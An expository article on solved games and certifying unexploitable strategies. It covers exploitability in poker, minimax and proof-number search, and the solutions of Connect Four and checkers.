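# Solved games as proof that a strategy cannot be exploited

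## What it means to certify that a strategy cannot be exploited

A game is solved when someone has worked out its result under perfect play, usually by computer but sometimes by a mathematical argument. Researchers have solved Connect Four, checkers, Othello and Go on small boards. In 2015 a group at the University of Alberta came so close to solving heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker, that a lifetime of play would not reveal the remaining error. Most of these computations also produced a strategy, and no opponent can do better against it than the best result possible against a perfect player, even if the opponent has read the program and has unlimited time to prepare. Strength alone does not guarantee this. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained an attacker that regularly beat a strong Go program.

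### Strategies, game value and exploitability

The guarantee applies to two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. A strategy for such a game assigns a probability to each legal move in every situation where the player might have to move. In checkers, the situation is the position on the board. In card games, a player sees only part of the position, so the strategy assigns probabilities for each information set, which is a group of game states that the player cannot tell apart. In Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, a player holding the queen does not know whether the opponent holds the jack or the king, and so has to use the same probabilities in both cases.

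A player who uses strategy σ against an opponent who uses τ gets an average result of u(σ, τ). The best response to σ is the τ that minimizes this result. An opponent who plays the best response knows σ completely, including its probabilities, but does not see hidden cards or know the outcomes of random choices in advance.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 gives every finite game of this kind a single game value v. It is the most that the first player can guarantee, and also the least to which the second player can hold the first:

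max over σ of [min over τ of u(σ, τ)] = min over τ of [max over σ of u(σ, τ)] = v

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. (In an ε-equilibrium neither gains more than ε.) In a two-player zero-sum game, each strategy in an equilibrium guarantees its owner the game value, whatever the other side does. Most strategies fall short of that, and exploitability measures by how much. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define it as the game value minus the strategy's expected result against its best response b(σ):

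ε(σ) = v − u(σ, b(σ))

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to analyse by hand. A win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. The game favours neither player, so v = 0. Suppose someone plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%.

- Against an opponent who always plays rock, this player wins 30% of rounds (with paper) and loses 30% (with scissors), for an average of 0.
- Against constant paper, the player wins 30% and loses 40%, for an average of −0.1.
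- Against constant scissors, the player wins 40% and loses 30%, for an average of +0.1.

An opponent who mixes the three moves gets a weighted average of these figures, so no mixture does better than always playing paper. The strategy's worst-case average payoff is therefore −0.1, and its exploitability is 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1, a tenth of the stake per round. A player who chooses each move with probability one third has an exploitability of zero.

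One can measure how far a strategy is from perfect without knowing v, the value of perfect play, which nobody knows in advance for a game like poker. Johanson and colleagues do this by letting the players alternate seats. The values of the two seats are equal and opposite, so v cancels when one adds up the shortfalls, leaving the average of what a best response wins against the program in each seat.

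### Why winning matches is not evidence enough

The rock-paper-scissors player above could have an excellent record against opponents who favour scissors. That record would keep improving without showing the player's weakness to paper.

If a single opponent wins 0.1 per round on average against a strategy, the strategy's exploitability is at least 0.1, because the best response does at least as well as any particular opponent. An upper bound is a claim about every possible opponent, so no number of won matches can prove it. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026), a paper on algorithms that gradually collect strategies for both players, expresses this as an equation in which exploitability in the full game equals exploitability against the strategies collected so far, plus a gap that is never negative. Computing an exact best response gives the size of this gap, which could otherwise be anything.

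A poker program can nearly match a top opponent and still lose heavily to a best response, the strategy that wins the most against it. Johanson and colleagues computed exact best responses to seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, measuring results in thousandths of a big blind (the betting unit) per game, or mbb/g. One version of the program Hyperborean lost to Rockhopper, the top-ranked entrant, by only 3 mbb/g, and a program called PULPO lost to Rockhopper by 9. A best response wins 135 mbb/g from that version of Hyperborean, 300 from Rockhopper and 399 from PULPO. By comparison, a program that folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g, and a strong professional hopes to win about 50.

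A program can get better match results than its predecessor and still be more exploitable. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, matched older programs against Cepheus, their nearly perfect player. Hyperborean's 2008 version lost 22.5 mbb/g to Cepheus and its 2009 version lost only 18.9, but its exploitability rose from 267 to 441 mbb/g between the two. The margins of error on the match results overlap slightly, so the improvement in play is not quite certain, but the increase in exploitability is certain because it was calculated exactly.

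Testing a strategy against a cleverer opponent still gives only a lower bound on how much it can lose. Timbers and colleagues used reinforcement learning (learning from wins and losses) to train an attacker against one fixed program at a time. In a version of no-limit hold'em with few bet sizes, they set the attacker against a player who always calls, a case simple enough that the most an attacker can win can be calculated exactly. Their attacker won 69% of that amount. Without the exact figure, they could not have known that it had missed almost a third.

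To get an upper bound, one fixes the strategy under test and lets the opponent do anything, which turns the game into a decision problem for one player. The calculation works backwards from the ends of the game, picking the opponent's most profitable move at each information set, to find the most that any opponent could win. This works for any strategy, good or bad, regardless of how it was found.

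The calculation has to account for the whole game, which is now routine for small games but remains the obstacle for large ones. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) came with a software library that computes exact exploitability for five benchmark games on ordinary hardware, using a representation about 1,000 times more compact than the game trees. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), on programs that exploit weak opponents while limiting their own risk, still lists a game small enough to solve and a best-response pass over the full tree as requirements for an exact certificate.

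### Minimax, alpha-beta pruning and the proof tree

In a game with no hidden information or chance, the same procedure can find both the game value and an unexploitable strategy. A finished game has a known result, and any other position is worth whatever its best move leads to. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, writes this as V(p) = max over m of −V(p·m), where p·m is the position after move m and the minus sign is there because the other player moves next. The minimax procedure applies this rule from the ends of the game back to the start. If every position offers b moves and the game lasts d plies (moves by one player), there are b^d lines of play to examine.

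Most of them are unnecessary. Suppose the first player chooses A, B or C, the second player chooses one of three replies, and the game ends. The table shows the first player's results.

| First player's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | draw | win | draw |
| B | loss | win | win |
| C | draw | loss | win |

Full minimax reads all nine entries and finds that A draws while B and C lose, so the value is a draw. Alpha-beta pruning, the standard shortcut, gets the same value from five entries. It reads all three entries for A, which is worth a draw. The first reply to B is a loss, and the second player can choose it, so the search skips B's other replies. The first reply to C is a draw, so C cannot be better than A, and the search skips the rest of C without determining that C loses.

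Those five entries prove two claims. The first player can get at least a draw by playing A, which takes three entries to prove, one for each reply. The first player cannot get more than a draw, because the second player has a reply to each of A, B and C that prevents a win. This also takes three entries, one of which is shared with the first claim. A proof tree always includes one move for the side whose claim is being proved and every legal reply for the opponent. Because the tree branches only at every other ply, it has about b^(d/2) lines instead of b^d, where b is the number of moves per position and d is the number of plies. With ten moves per position and twenty plies, that means ten billion lines instead of a hundred billion billion. Alpha-beta search comes near this figure only if it tries the best moves first, and with bad ordering the saving can disappear.

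Together the two claims certify the strategy "play A". It always gets at least a draw, and no strategy can guarantee more, so its exploitability is zero. Solvers often prove the claims in separate searches. In *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards*, Van der Werf and Winands run one search with the target just below the score they expect and another with it just above. If the first player wins every point on the board, one search is enough, since no higher score exists.

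Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, treats such a claim as a yes-or-no question on an AND/OR tree, such as "can the first player at least draw?" One good move is enough where the first player moves (an OR node), but every reply has to be satisfactory where the opponent moves (an AND node). Allis then measures the remaining work with two counts. The proof number is the smallest number of unexamined end points that would have to be "yes" to prove the claim, and the disproof number is the smallest number that would have to be "no" to refute it. Before any entry in the table above is examined, both numbers are 3, because a proof needs a "yes" for all three replies to one move, and a refutation needs a "no" for one reply to each of the three moves.

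In an unsolved game tree, any set of end points that would together prove a claim shares at least one end point with any set that would together refute it. Allis proved that the smallest such sets always overlap. His proof-number search always examines an end point that lies in both, so it works towards a proof and a refutation at the same time.

### Three levels of solution

"Solved" had meant several things before Allis separated them, with two terms suggested by Paul Colley and one by Donald Michie.

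A game is *ultra-weakly solved* when the value of the starting position is known. The standard example is Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy herself, because an extra stone never hurts its owner. Both players would then win, which is impossible. Since Hex cannot end in a draw, the first player must win with perfect play, on a board of any size. But this argument proves that a winning strategy exists without identifying one, so an ultra-weak solution does not certify that any particular strategy cannot be exploited.

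A game is *weakly solved* when a known strategy achieves the game's value from the starting position, for both players, with reasonable resources. This is the lowest level that certifies a strategy, and Allis does not count a game as solved below it. By reasonable resources, Allis meant a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes per move. Without this limit, chess would already be weakly solved, because a full alpha-beta search would eventually finish and play correctly.

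A weak solution guarantees only the game's value from the starting position. Tic-tac-toe is a draw, so a program that has weakly solved it only has to draw, and it may pass up a win when its opponent makes a mistake. A *strongly solved* game has a strategy that achieves the value of every legal position, so a program that follows it takes advantage of every mistake that changes the result. A complete table of values is not enough to play this way. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) points out that a program which always picks a move of the highest value in the same fixed way may keep repeating positions and never complete its win.

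Takizawa has since added a level between weak and strong solutions. A semi-strong solution covers every position that can arise when at least one player makes no mistakes. This is enough for a program to play perfectly from the first move against an opponent who makes mistakes. Takizawa computed a semi-strong solution for Othello on a 6×6 board. An attempt to list every reachable position in that game ran out of storage after more than four trillion positions.

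Bowling and colleagues keep only the first two of these levels for games with hidden information. They call a zero-sum game ultra-weakly solved when someone has computed its value, and weakly solved when someone has computed an equilibrium strategy. "Strongly solved" has no clear meaning in these games, because a position after the start need not have a unique value.

When a game has hidden information, the value of a position can depend on a strategy that the player cannot see. Suppose one player in rock-paper-scissors writes down a move and hides it before the other chooses. The second player's position is worth 0 if the first player chose each move a third of the time, but 0.1 if the first player chose one move 40% of the time and the other two 30% each, although the second player sees the same thing in both cases. In checkers, the board alone determines the value of a position, so one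 can solve a late position and store the answer. The value of a poker hand late in the game depends on how often the opponent would have bet or folded other hands earlier.

Poker values are averages over many deals and can be any real number, while checkers values can only be a win, draw or loss. Solvers approximate poker values, and a poker strategy is usually certified as having a small exploitability rather than zero.

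### What the guarantee leaves out

A certificate applies to one strategy under one exact set of rules. If someone retrains the program or changes its probabilities, the old bound no longer applies. Small differences in the rules matter too. Van der Werf and Winands used Chinese rules for Go, which count the points each side occupies or controls, whereas Japanese rules count surrounded territory and prisoners. They estimate that the two methods differ by a point in about half of all games. Takizawa similarly notes that playing Othello for the largest margin is a different game from playing merely to win, and the best moves may differ.

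An unexploitable strategy will not necessarily win much either, so low exploitability is the wrong thing to optimise if the aim is to make money from a known field of weak players. The perfect rock-paper-scissors player only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, although anybody who noticed the pattern could win every round. Timbers and colleagues found the same in Leduc poker, a six-card toy game, where a near-equilibrium strategy won only about 30% of what was available from a weak opponent. PULPO, one of the most exploitable programs that Johanson and colleagues measured, won the 2010 event that rewarded total winnings against the other entrants.

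Exploitability is also a crude measure of skill in games where nothing is hidden. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. In poker, exploitability distinguishes more finely between strategies, but it still measures losses to an opponent who knows the whole strategy. Johanson and colleagues doubted that anyone without that knowledge could win the full 135 mbb/g from Hyperborean.

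With three or more players the guarantee fails, because it relied on one player's gain being the other's loss. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol all start at zero. Ann switches to a move that wins one unit from Bob and loses one to Carol, which leaves Ann at zero, Bob at −1 and Carol at +1. Bob can then switch to a move that brings him back to zero and puts Ann at −1. Carol stays at +1 without ever changing her move.

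Games with more than two players also have no unique value to aim for. In a two-player zero-sum game, each side can pick any equilibrium strategy and still get the game value. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that with more players, each may pick a strategy from a different equilibrium, and the combination can be arbitrarily bad for them. Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which everyone chooses a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. The players are evenly spaced in every equilibrium, but rotating the whole arrangement gives another equilibrium, so players who each choose their own rotation may land side by side. Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus plays six-player poker at a superhuman level without the guarantee that an equilibrium strategy gives in a two-player zero-sum game, and Li and Huang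 note that the solution of heads-up limit hold'em has no multiplayer counterpart.

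## Connect Four, from winning rules to a complete table

Connect Four has two players, no chance and no hidden information, so minimax applies directly. The players take turns dropping discs into an upright board of seven columns and six rows, and each disc falls to the lowest free square in its column. The first player to line up four discs horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins, and a full board with no such line is a draw. About 4.5 trillion positions can occur.

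James D. Allen and Victor Allis independently solved Connect Four in October 1988, and both found that the first player wins. Tromp, in *John's Connect Four Playground*, dates Allen's announcement to 1 October and Allis's to 15 days later. Allen used a brute-force program that checked about six billion positions. Allis's master's thesis, *A Knowledge-based Approach of Connect-Four* (1988), replaced much of the search with strategic rules that he could prove correct.

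### Proving a draw without search

Allis calls the first player White and the second Black, and he names squares as in chess, with columns a to g and rows 1 to 6. His rules rest on a parity argument. Suppose every column has an even number of empty squares and White is to move. Black can then answer each of White's moves by playing directly on top of it. If Black does this for the rest of the game, White gets the remaining squares in odd rows and Black gets those in even rows, regardless of the order in which White chooses columns.

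Black cannot play this way from the start, because White would collect the whole bottom row and line up four discs there. Later in the game it can be enough for a draw, as in this position from the thesis, with White (W) to move:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **6** | | | | W | | | |
| **5** | | | | B | | | |
| **4** | | | | W | | | |
| **3** | | | | B | | | |
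| **2** | | | B | W | | | |
| **1** | | | W | B | | | |

Allis's most basic rule, Claimeven, applies to two empty squares, one directly above the other, with the upper one in an even row. Black leaves the lower square to White and then takes the upper one, so White cannot complete any line that includes the upper square. In the position above, Black can apply Claimeven to all 17 pairs of empty squares at once.

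The board has 69 possible lines of four. White cannot complete the twelve horizontal lines in rows 1, 3 and 5, because each includes a square in column d and Black already has d1, d3 and d5. White also cannot complete the three vertical lines in column d, which is full. Each of the other 54 lines includes an even-row square outside column d, and Black either has that square already (c2) or will get it by Claimeven. White therefore cannot win. This holds for all of the roughly 23 billion orders in which White could fill the remaining squares, so there is no need to examine them individually.

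Claimeven alone is often not enough, and Allis proved eight more rules. One of these, Baseinverse, uses two squares that are both available immediately. If White takes one, Black takes the other, so White cannot complete a line that needs both. For instance, Black can use a1 and b1 to stop the line from a1 to d1. But Black cannot also rely on Claimeven for b1 and b2, because if White played b1, Black would have to reply at both a1 and b2. Allis worked out when a player can combine each pair of rules.

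His program, VICTOR, lists every way of applying the nine rules in a position and notes which lines each application stops. It then looks for a compatible set that stops every line White could still complete. If even one line is left over, the result is inconclusive, because White might turn that line into a threat that Black must answer instead of making the replies the rules require.

Some rules can prove a win for Black. Suppose Black has c2, d2 and e2, and both f1 and f2 are empty. White will eventually run out of other moves and have to play f1, and Black then wins at f2. Allis calls this rule Aftereven. VICTOR used it only to rule out White's lines, so it still classified such positions as "at least a draw" for Black.

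White can use the rules too, but only after changing the parity, which usually takes a threat in an odd row. Suppose White has three discs of a line and needs only a3. Black cannot play a2, because White would answer at a3 and win. White does not want to play a2 either, since Black would then block at a3. The five squares from a2 to a6 therefore stay empty while the players fill the other 37. White moves first, so White also fills the 37th, and Black must then play a2. White wins this way if White can also use the rules to stop every line that Black could complete in the meantime.

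Such a certificate is only as reliable as the proofs of its rules, and rules that look sensible can fail. In Allis's tic-tac-toe example, a player wins immediately if possible, otherwise blocks, otherwise takes the centre, and otherwise takes a corner. An opponent who starts in one corner and then takes the opposite one beats this player.

### From rules to a solved game

On the standard board, White has four different first moves, since the other three are mirror images. For three of them, a1, b1 and c1, VICTOR found a set of rules that guarantees Black at least a draw after replying on the next square towards the centre.

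After the centre move, d1, the rules could not determine the result, so VICTOR had to search. It applied the rules to each new position and could stop as soon as they proved a result. It chose what to examine next using two counts much like the proof and disproof numbers that Allis defined later. Searching the variations that prove White's win took about 350 hours of processor time on two Sun-4 computers. Mistakes and hardware trouble brought the total to more than 1,000 hours. One mistake came after d1 and c1, when Allis preferred c2 for White over VICTOR's suggestion, f1. A long search showed that c2 allows Black to draw, whereas f1 wins.

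White often has only one move that keeps the certain win. *Expert Play in Connect-Four* (Allen, 1990) analyses one expert game in which 11 of White's first 15 moves were forced in this way.

Allis stored the winning lines in a database of about half a million positions. When VICTOR plays White, it looks up a winning move in the database, or uses the rules if the position isn't there. A move takes a few seconds at most. This is a weak solution, and it leaves out most positions that arise only after White has made a mistake.

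In misère Connect Four, a variant in which the player who connects four discs loses, rules alone are enough from the first move. *Misere Connect Four is Solved* (Steele and Larremore, 2024) proves that the second player wins on the standard board and gives explicit strategies that a person can follow. It also solves the variant for every board size and every length of line, whereas a computer search has to start again when the board changes.

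### Tromp's database of early positions

John Tromp set out to solve the game strongly, which meant covering positions that neither Allen nor Allis had needed. He computed the result of each of the 184,275 positions that can occur after eight plies. This took about 40,000 hours on workstations at CWI, a Dutch research institute, more than a hundred times as long as Allis's winning variations took.

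The database stops at eight plies because a program can find the remaining values by search. From a position with fewer than eight discs, the program searches forward until it reaches positions in the database and reads their values. From a position with more than eight, it searches to the end of the game, which takes seconds because so much of the board is already full. Tromp's program reads the database from a compressed file of about 12 kilobytes. The database and search together give the value of every position, but most values aren't stored, so the program has to compute them each time.

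### Building a complete table backwards

The standard way to produce a table of every value is retrograde analysis, which also produced the endgame databases for checkers. It starts from finished games. In Connect Four, the longest games end at ply 42 with a full board, and the rules determine the result. A position at ply 41 can lead only to a full board, so its value follows from those results. Positions at ply 40 lead only to ply 41, and so on back to the empty board. One pass is enough because every move adds a disc, so no position can repeat within a game.

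Allis considered building a complete table in 1988 but decided that it was not yet realistic. The computer would have to hold the values for two neighbouring plies at once, and he estimated that the largest pair, with 36 and 37 discs, would need at least four terabytes. His estimate included many positions that cannot occur in play, and his total for the whole game, 71 trillion positions, was nearly 16 times the true number.

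Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 CONNECTFOUR on Consumer Grade Hardware*, completed the table by processing whole sets of positions at once. The program encodes each position as a string of bits and represents a set of strings as a binary decision diagram, a flowchart in which each box tests the value of one bit. The result leads to another box or to a final "yes" or "no" on whether the string belongs to the set. The program keeps only one copy of any identical parts of the chart and leaves out any test whose result makes no difference.

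About 550 billion strings of 40 bits contain an even number of 1s, but a flowchart for that set needs only 79 boxes, because each step depends only on whether the count so far is even or odd. A program can also compute the overlap or union of two sets from their flowcharts, without listing the members.

Böck's program begins with a forward pass. It starts with a set containing only the empty board and applies every legal move to all the unfinished positions in the set at once, which gives the set for the next ply. Repeating this gives a set for every ply, and together these sets contain exactly the positions that can occur.

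The program then works backwards. On a full board, the position is a draw unless the last disc completed a line, in which case the player who would have moved next has lost. At each earlier ply, the program divides the positions by their value for the player to move:

- A position is a win if the game is unfinished and at least one move leads to a position that is a loss for the opponent.
- It is a draw if the game is unfinished, no move wins, and at least one move leads to a draw.
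- It is a loss in all other cases, including those where the opponent has just completed a line.

The size of the charts depends on how the bits describe the board. Stefan Edelkamp and Peter Kissmann, who pioneered the use of these charts for such games, used 85 bits, two for each square and one for the player to move. They proved that with this encoding the charts grow exponentially with the size of the board. Böck used 50 bits, seven for each column and one for the player to move. In each column, the highest 1 marks the first free square. Below it, a 1 stands for a disc of the first player and a 0 for a disc of the second. A column with a first-player disc at the bottom and a second-player disc on top of it reads 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 from the bottom up. The seventh bit holds the marker when the column is full.

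The computation took 47 hours on one processor core with 128 GB of memory. The finished table occupies 89.6 GB, or about a sixth of a bit per position. A plain list with two bits per position would take more than a terabyte.

In 2014, Edelkamp, Kissmann and a colleague estimated that a hybrid of this method and ordinary search would need 93 days on a machine with 192 GB. Böck's run was about 47 times shorter, but the comparison is loose because the 93 days were a projection, the hybrid deliberately ran slower to save memory, and processors improved over the next decade. The new encoding's advantage is clearer on Böck's own machine, where 128 GB was not enough to solve the game with the older encoding. The new table also agrees with the part of the solution that the 2014 group published.

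The table contains only wins, draws and losses. To find the quickest win, Böck added an alpha-beta search that uses the table. The search took 9.2 seconds to confirm that the first player wins in 41 plies by starting in the centre, compared with 128 seconds without the table.

### What the solution certifies for each seat

The first player can force a win in Connect Four. A strategy that always wins cannot be exploited, and Allis's database and rules provide one.

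The second player loses Connect Four if both sides play perfectly. If a loss counts as −1, the second player's game value is v = −1. No strategy can do worse than that, so every second-player strategy has an exploitability of −1 − (−1) = 0. This includes always dropping a disc into the leftmost column with room, and playing at random. Zero exploitability therefore does not distinguish good play from bad for the second player. If two players alternate seats, a program's exploitability comes entirely from the games in which it moves first.

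Which player has the empty guarantee depends on the board's width. Tromp solved boards six rows high and four to nine columns wide, and the first player wins only on the standard width of seven. With six columns the second player wins, so every first-player strategy there is trivially unexploitable.

With a strong solution, the second player knows what result to aim for whenever the first player makes a mistake. According to Böck's table, only one of the seven first moves wins, while two draw and four lose. Allis's rules had shown only that the second player gets at least a draw after any first move outside the centre, so a player who relied on them could settle for a draw in a won position. The second player can also easily waste the opportunity, since the first player is winning again in 20 of the 42 positions that can follow a first move outside the centre and a reply.

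A semi-strong solution is enough to punish every such mistake, and Takizawa found that for Connect Four it is 9,074 times smaller than the strong solution. He used exact values that were already available, so the figure measures the size of the solution, not the work needed to find it.

Even a strong solution does not help the second player choose a move if the first player makes no mistakes. After a correct start in the centre, all seven replies lose, so the table gives them the same value. Ranking them requires a different score, such as one that counts a slow loss as better than a quick one. If the second player always chooses the leftmost of equally valued moves, an opponent can win at ply 7 by stacking four discs in another column, whereas a perfect defender holds out until ply 41. Measured by the length of the game, the leftmost-column strategy therefore has an exploitability of 34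 plies instead of zero. Any first-player strategy that always wins still achieves the value of the game under the new score, because the first player's last disc goes in at ply 41.

Public solvers already use scores of this kind. The program described in Connect 4 Solver's *Rules of the Game* scores each available move by its result and the number of moves left. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) evaluates trained game-playing programs against a solver that gives both the result and the exact distance to the end of the game.

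The longest defence is not necessarily the best one against an opponent who makes mistakes. Allen found it hard to grade the second player's moves in one opening because that player was "destined to lose in any event", and he pointed out alternatives that would require the first player to take care. Allis planned to use VICTOR to look for lines in which an imperfect White could easily go wrong. How well such a line works depends on the mistakes a particular opponent tends to make, and the result and length of a perfectly played game don't measure those.

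## Checkers and Othello, proved from the opening position

Böck's complete table for Connect Four covers 4.5 trillion positions. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20, roughly a hundred million times as many, and 8×8 Othello has around 10^28. Complete tables of these games would be far too big to store, so the people who solved them aimed for weak solutions. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta announced that checkers is a draw, after a project that began in 1989. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proved that Othello is also a draw.

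In checkers, each side starts with twelve pieces. An ordinary piece, or checker, moves one square diagonally forward and becomes a king when it reaches the far side. Kings can also move backward. A piece captures by jumping over an enemy piece, and a player who can capture must do so.

### A table for the last ten pieces

The group solved the end of the game first, using retrograde analysis, the backwards method that Böck used for Connect Four. Captured pieces never return, so a position with ten pieces can lead only to positions with ten or fewer, and a program can solve these without analysing fuller boards. The resulting tables, called endgame databases, give the value of all 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces, which make up less than a ten-millionth of the positions in the game.

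Even these positions were too many to process together. *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases* (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, 2004) describes splitting them into slices, first by the number of pieces on each side, then by the number of kings, and then by how far each side's leading checker had advanced. Kings never turn back into checkers and checkers never retreat, so play moves between slices in one direction. The program could therefore finish a slice before starting on those that lead into it. The positions with five pieces on each side filled 630 slices, and the largest single computation covered 171 billion positions.

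Within a slice, the program starts with the positions in which the player to move can capture. The player must then capture, and every capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, whose value is already in the databases. This typically settles more than 60% of the slice. The program then looks up the values of moves by the leading checkers, since those moves lead into slices it has already finished.

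For the remaining positions, the program goes over the slice repeatedly, marking wins and losses from the values of the positions that can follow. When a pass changes nothing, the positions left are draws, because neither player can force a win in them. Some slices took more than 180 passes, so a winning player there may need more than 180 plies just to force a capture or safely advance the leading checker by one square.

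The databases fit into 237 gigabytes, at about 154 positions per byte. To save space, the group recorded whether each position is a win, loss or draw, but not the number of moves to the end. They also dropped the values of positions in which either side could capture, about three quarters of the total, because a program can recompute these by playing a few moves and looking up the results. The remaining values were mostly long runs of the same value, so the group could store just the lengths of the runs.

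### Searching forward from the opening

Checkers starts with 24 pieces, so a forward search had to connect the opening to the databases. One program, the proof-tree manager, kept the unfinished proof on disk and picked out the positions that still needed a value. It sent several hundred positions at a time to other computers, which ran up to two solvers on each position. The project used about 50 of these computers in its last year.

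The first solver was Chinook, the group's championship program. It spent about 15 seconds on an alpha-beta search 17 to 23 plies deep and returned a score in which a one-checker advantage counts as 100 points. Occasionally it found a forced win or loss, but usually the score was only an estimate. In that case, a second solver spent up to 100 seconds searching for a proof. It could return an exact value, a bound such as "at least a draw", or nothing.

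The manager and the second solver both used proof-number search, which relies on Allis's proof and disproof numbers, the fewest unexamined positions that would have to turn out "yes" to prove a claim or "no" to refute it. Kishimoto, Winands and colleagues, in *Game-Tree Search Using Proof Numbers*, give the rules for updating these numbers:

- An unexamined position has a proof number and a disproof number of 1.
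- A position with the answer "yes" has a proof number of 0 and a disproof number of ∞. For "no" it is the other way round.
- Where the side trying to prove the claim moves, the proof number is the smallest among the positions that can follow, and the disproof number is the sum of theirs.
- Where the opponent moves, the proof number is the sum and the disproof number is the smallest.

The first moves of checkers show how this works. Players number the squares from 1 to 32. Black's pieces start on 1 to 12 and White's on 21 to 32, and 09-13 means a move from square 9 to square 13. Black moves first and has seven legal moves, and White has seven replies to each. Suppose the claim is that Black can at least draw, and the program has listed all 49 positions after White's reply but hasn't examined any of them.

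| What the search has found | After 09-13: proof, disproof | Starting position: proof, disproof |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 7, 1 | 7, 7 |
| Black at least draws after 09-13 22-17 | 6, 1 | 6, 7 |
| Black loses after 09-13 22-17 | ∞, 0 | 7, 6 |

In the first row, the proof number is 7 because Black needs a good answer to all seven of White's replies to 09-13. A single winning reply for White would refute the move. The second and third rows show how the first result could change these numbers. If Black at least draws after 22-17, only six replies to 09-13 are left to deal with. If Black loses, 09-13 is refuted, and White has to refute only the six other first moves.

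To choose the next position, the search starts at the top and follows the smallest proof number where Black moves and the smallest disproof number where White moves, until it reaches an unexamined position. After the result in the second row, it goes back to 09-13, because 6 is less than 7. The same rule steers it toward lines with few choices. Adding the only legal move from a position leaves both numbers at 1, whereas adding eight legal moves raises one of the numbers to 8, and the search may turn elsewhere.

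Plain proof-number search keeps the whole tree in memory and updates the counts after every step. The second solver used df-pn, a variant that stays in one part of the tree for as long as that part remains the best choice. In an example from Kishimoto and colleagues, five possible moves have proof numbers 15, 6, 5, 2 and 8. The fourth move has the lowest number and remains the best choice until its number exceeds 5, the next lowest. Df-pn therefore works below that move until its number reaches 6 or a similar limit on the disproof number stops it. Df-pn needs only a table of fixed size, which left the checkers group more memory for the endgame databases.

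### Raising the threshold

*Solving Checkers* describes the method for the White Doctor, a difficult tournament opening and the first that Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues solved. They provisionally accepted Chinook's estimates for hopeless positions. Proving each one immediately would have wasted a lot of time, since many would later turn out to be irrelevant.

The manager began with a threshold of 125 points, an advantage of one and a quarter checkers. It treated any position scoring above 125 as a likely win and any below −125 as a likely loss, and completed a proof on that assumption. It then raised the threshold by 5 points, which reopened some of the likely results, and repaired the proof. This continued until the threshold passed the highest possible score and no assumptions were left. Each round could build on the previous round's tree, much as a program searching one ply deeper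 can reuse its earlier results.

The second solver saved effort in a similar way. If Chinook's score was more than twice the threshold, the solver postponed the proof search. Otherwise it began with the easier of two questions. For a position that looked winning, it first tried to prove that the position was not a loss. Everyone expected checkers to be a draw, so the proof often needed only this result.

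The group also gave the manager a line of play that human experts considered best for both sides. The manager solved the last position of that line, then the one before it, and so on back to the start. The proof did not depend on the experts being right, but without their line the program spent a lot of time looking for the important variations.

### Nineteen openings

Schaeffer and colleagues expected to need about 50 openings, each three plies long, to settle the starting position. In the end 19 were enough.

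| Black's first move | White's reply | Black's next move | Result for Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09-13 | 22-17 | 13-22 (forced) | draw |
| 09-13 | each of the six others | one chosen answer to each | draw |
| 09-14 | 23-18 | 14-23 (forced) | at most a draw |
| 10-14 | 23-18 | 14-23 (forced) | at most a draw |
| 10-15 | 22-18 | 15-22 (forced) | at most a draw |
| 11-15 | 22-18 | 15-22 (forced) | at most a draw |
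| 11-16 | 23-19 | 16-23 (forced) | at most a draw |
| 12-16 | 24-19 | all seven legal moves | a loss after 09-13, at most a draw after the rest |

If Black opens with 09-13 and White replies 22-17, Black has to capture with 13-22. The solvers proved that this capture leads to a draw, so the position after 22-17 is also a draw. After 21-17, Black has a choice of moves. The solvers examined only 05-09, which draws, and Black might have something better, so they proved only that Black gets at least a draw. The same is true of White's five other replies. White will choose whichever reply is worst for Black. Since 22-17 gives Black exactly a draw and the other replies give Black at least that, 09-13 is worth exactly a draw.

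Black's six other first moves might still have been better. To rule this out, the group needed one adequate White reply to each. For five of the moves, they picked a reply that forces Black to capture, so they had to examine only one opening for each. After 12-16, White could also have forced a capture with 23-19, but human experts consider that line winning for Black, and the group's early analysis supported this view. They chose 24-19 instead and had to examine all seven of Black's answers.

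These results prove the two claims that every exact solution needs. The seven openings that begin with 09-13 show that Black can get at least a draw. White's reply 22-17 to 09-13 and the twelve openings that begin with other moves show that White can too.

The stored tree has about 10^7 positions, each representing a search of about 10^7 more, so the forward search covered some 10^14 positions. The longest line is 154 ply. The solver may have searched another 20 ply or more past the end of that line before reaching the databases, where play can continue for hundreds of ply. Much of this work was unnecessary in hindsight. The manager sent the solvers about 15.1 million positions, and after the group pruned those the proof did not use, 3.3 million remained and the longest line was 94 ply.

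### Why forced captures made the method work

The two halves of the computation could meet because of forced captures. Forced captures take pieces off the board quickly, so lines from the opening soon get down to ten pieces. They also let the group settle most of each database slice by looking up positions with fewer pieces, and they reduce the number of openings.

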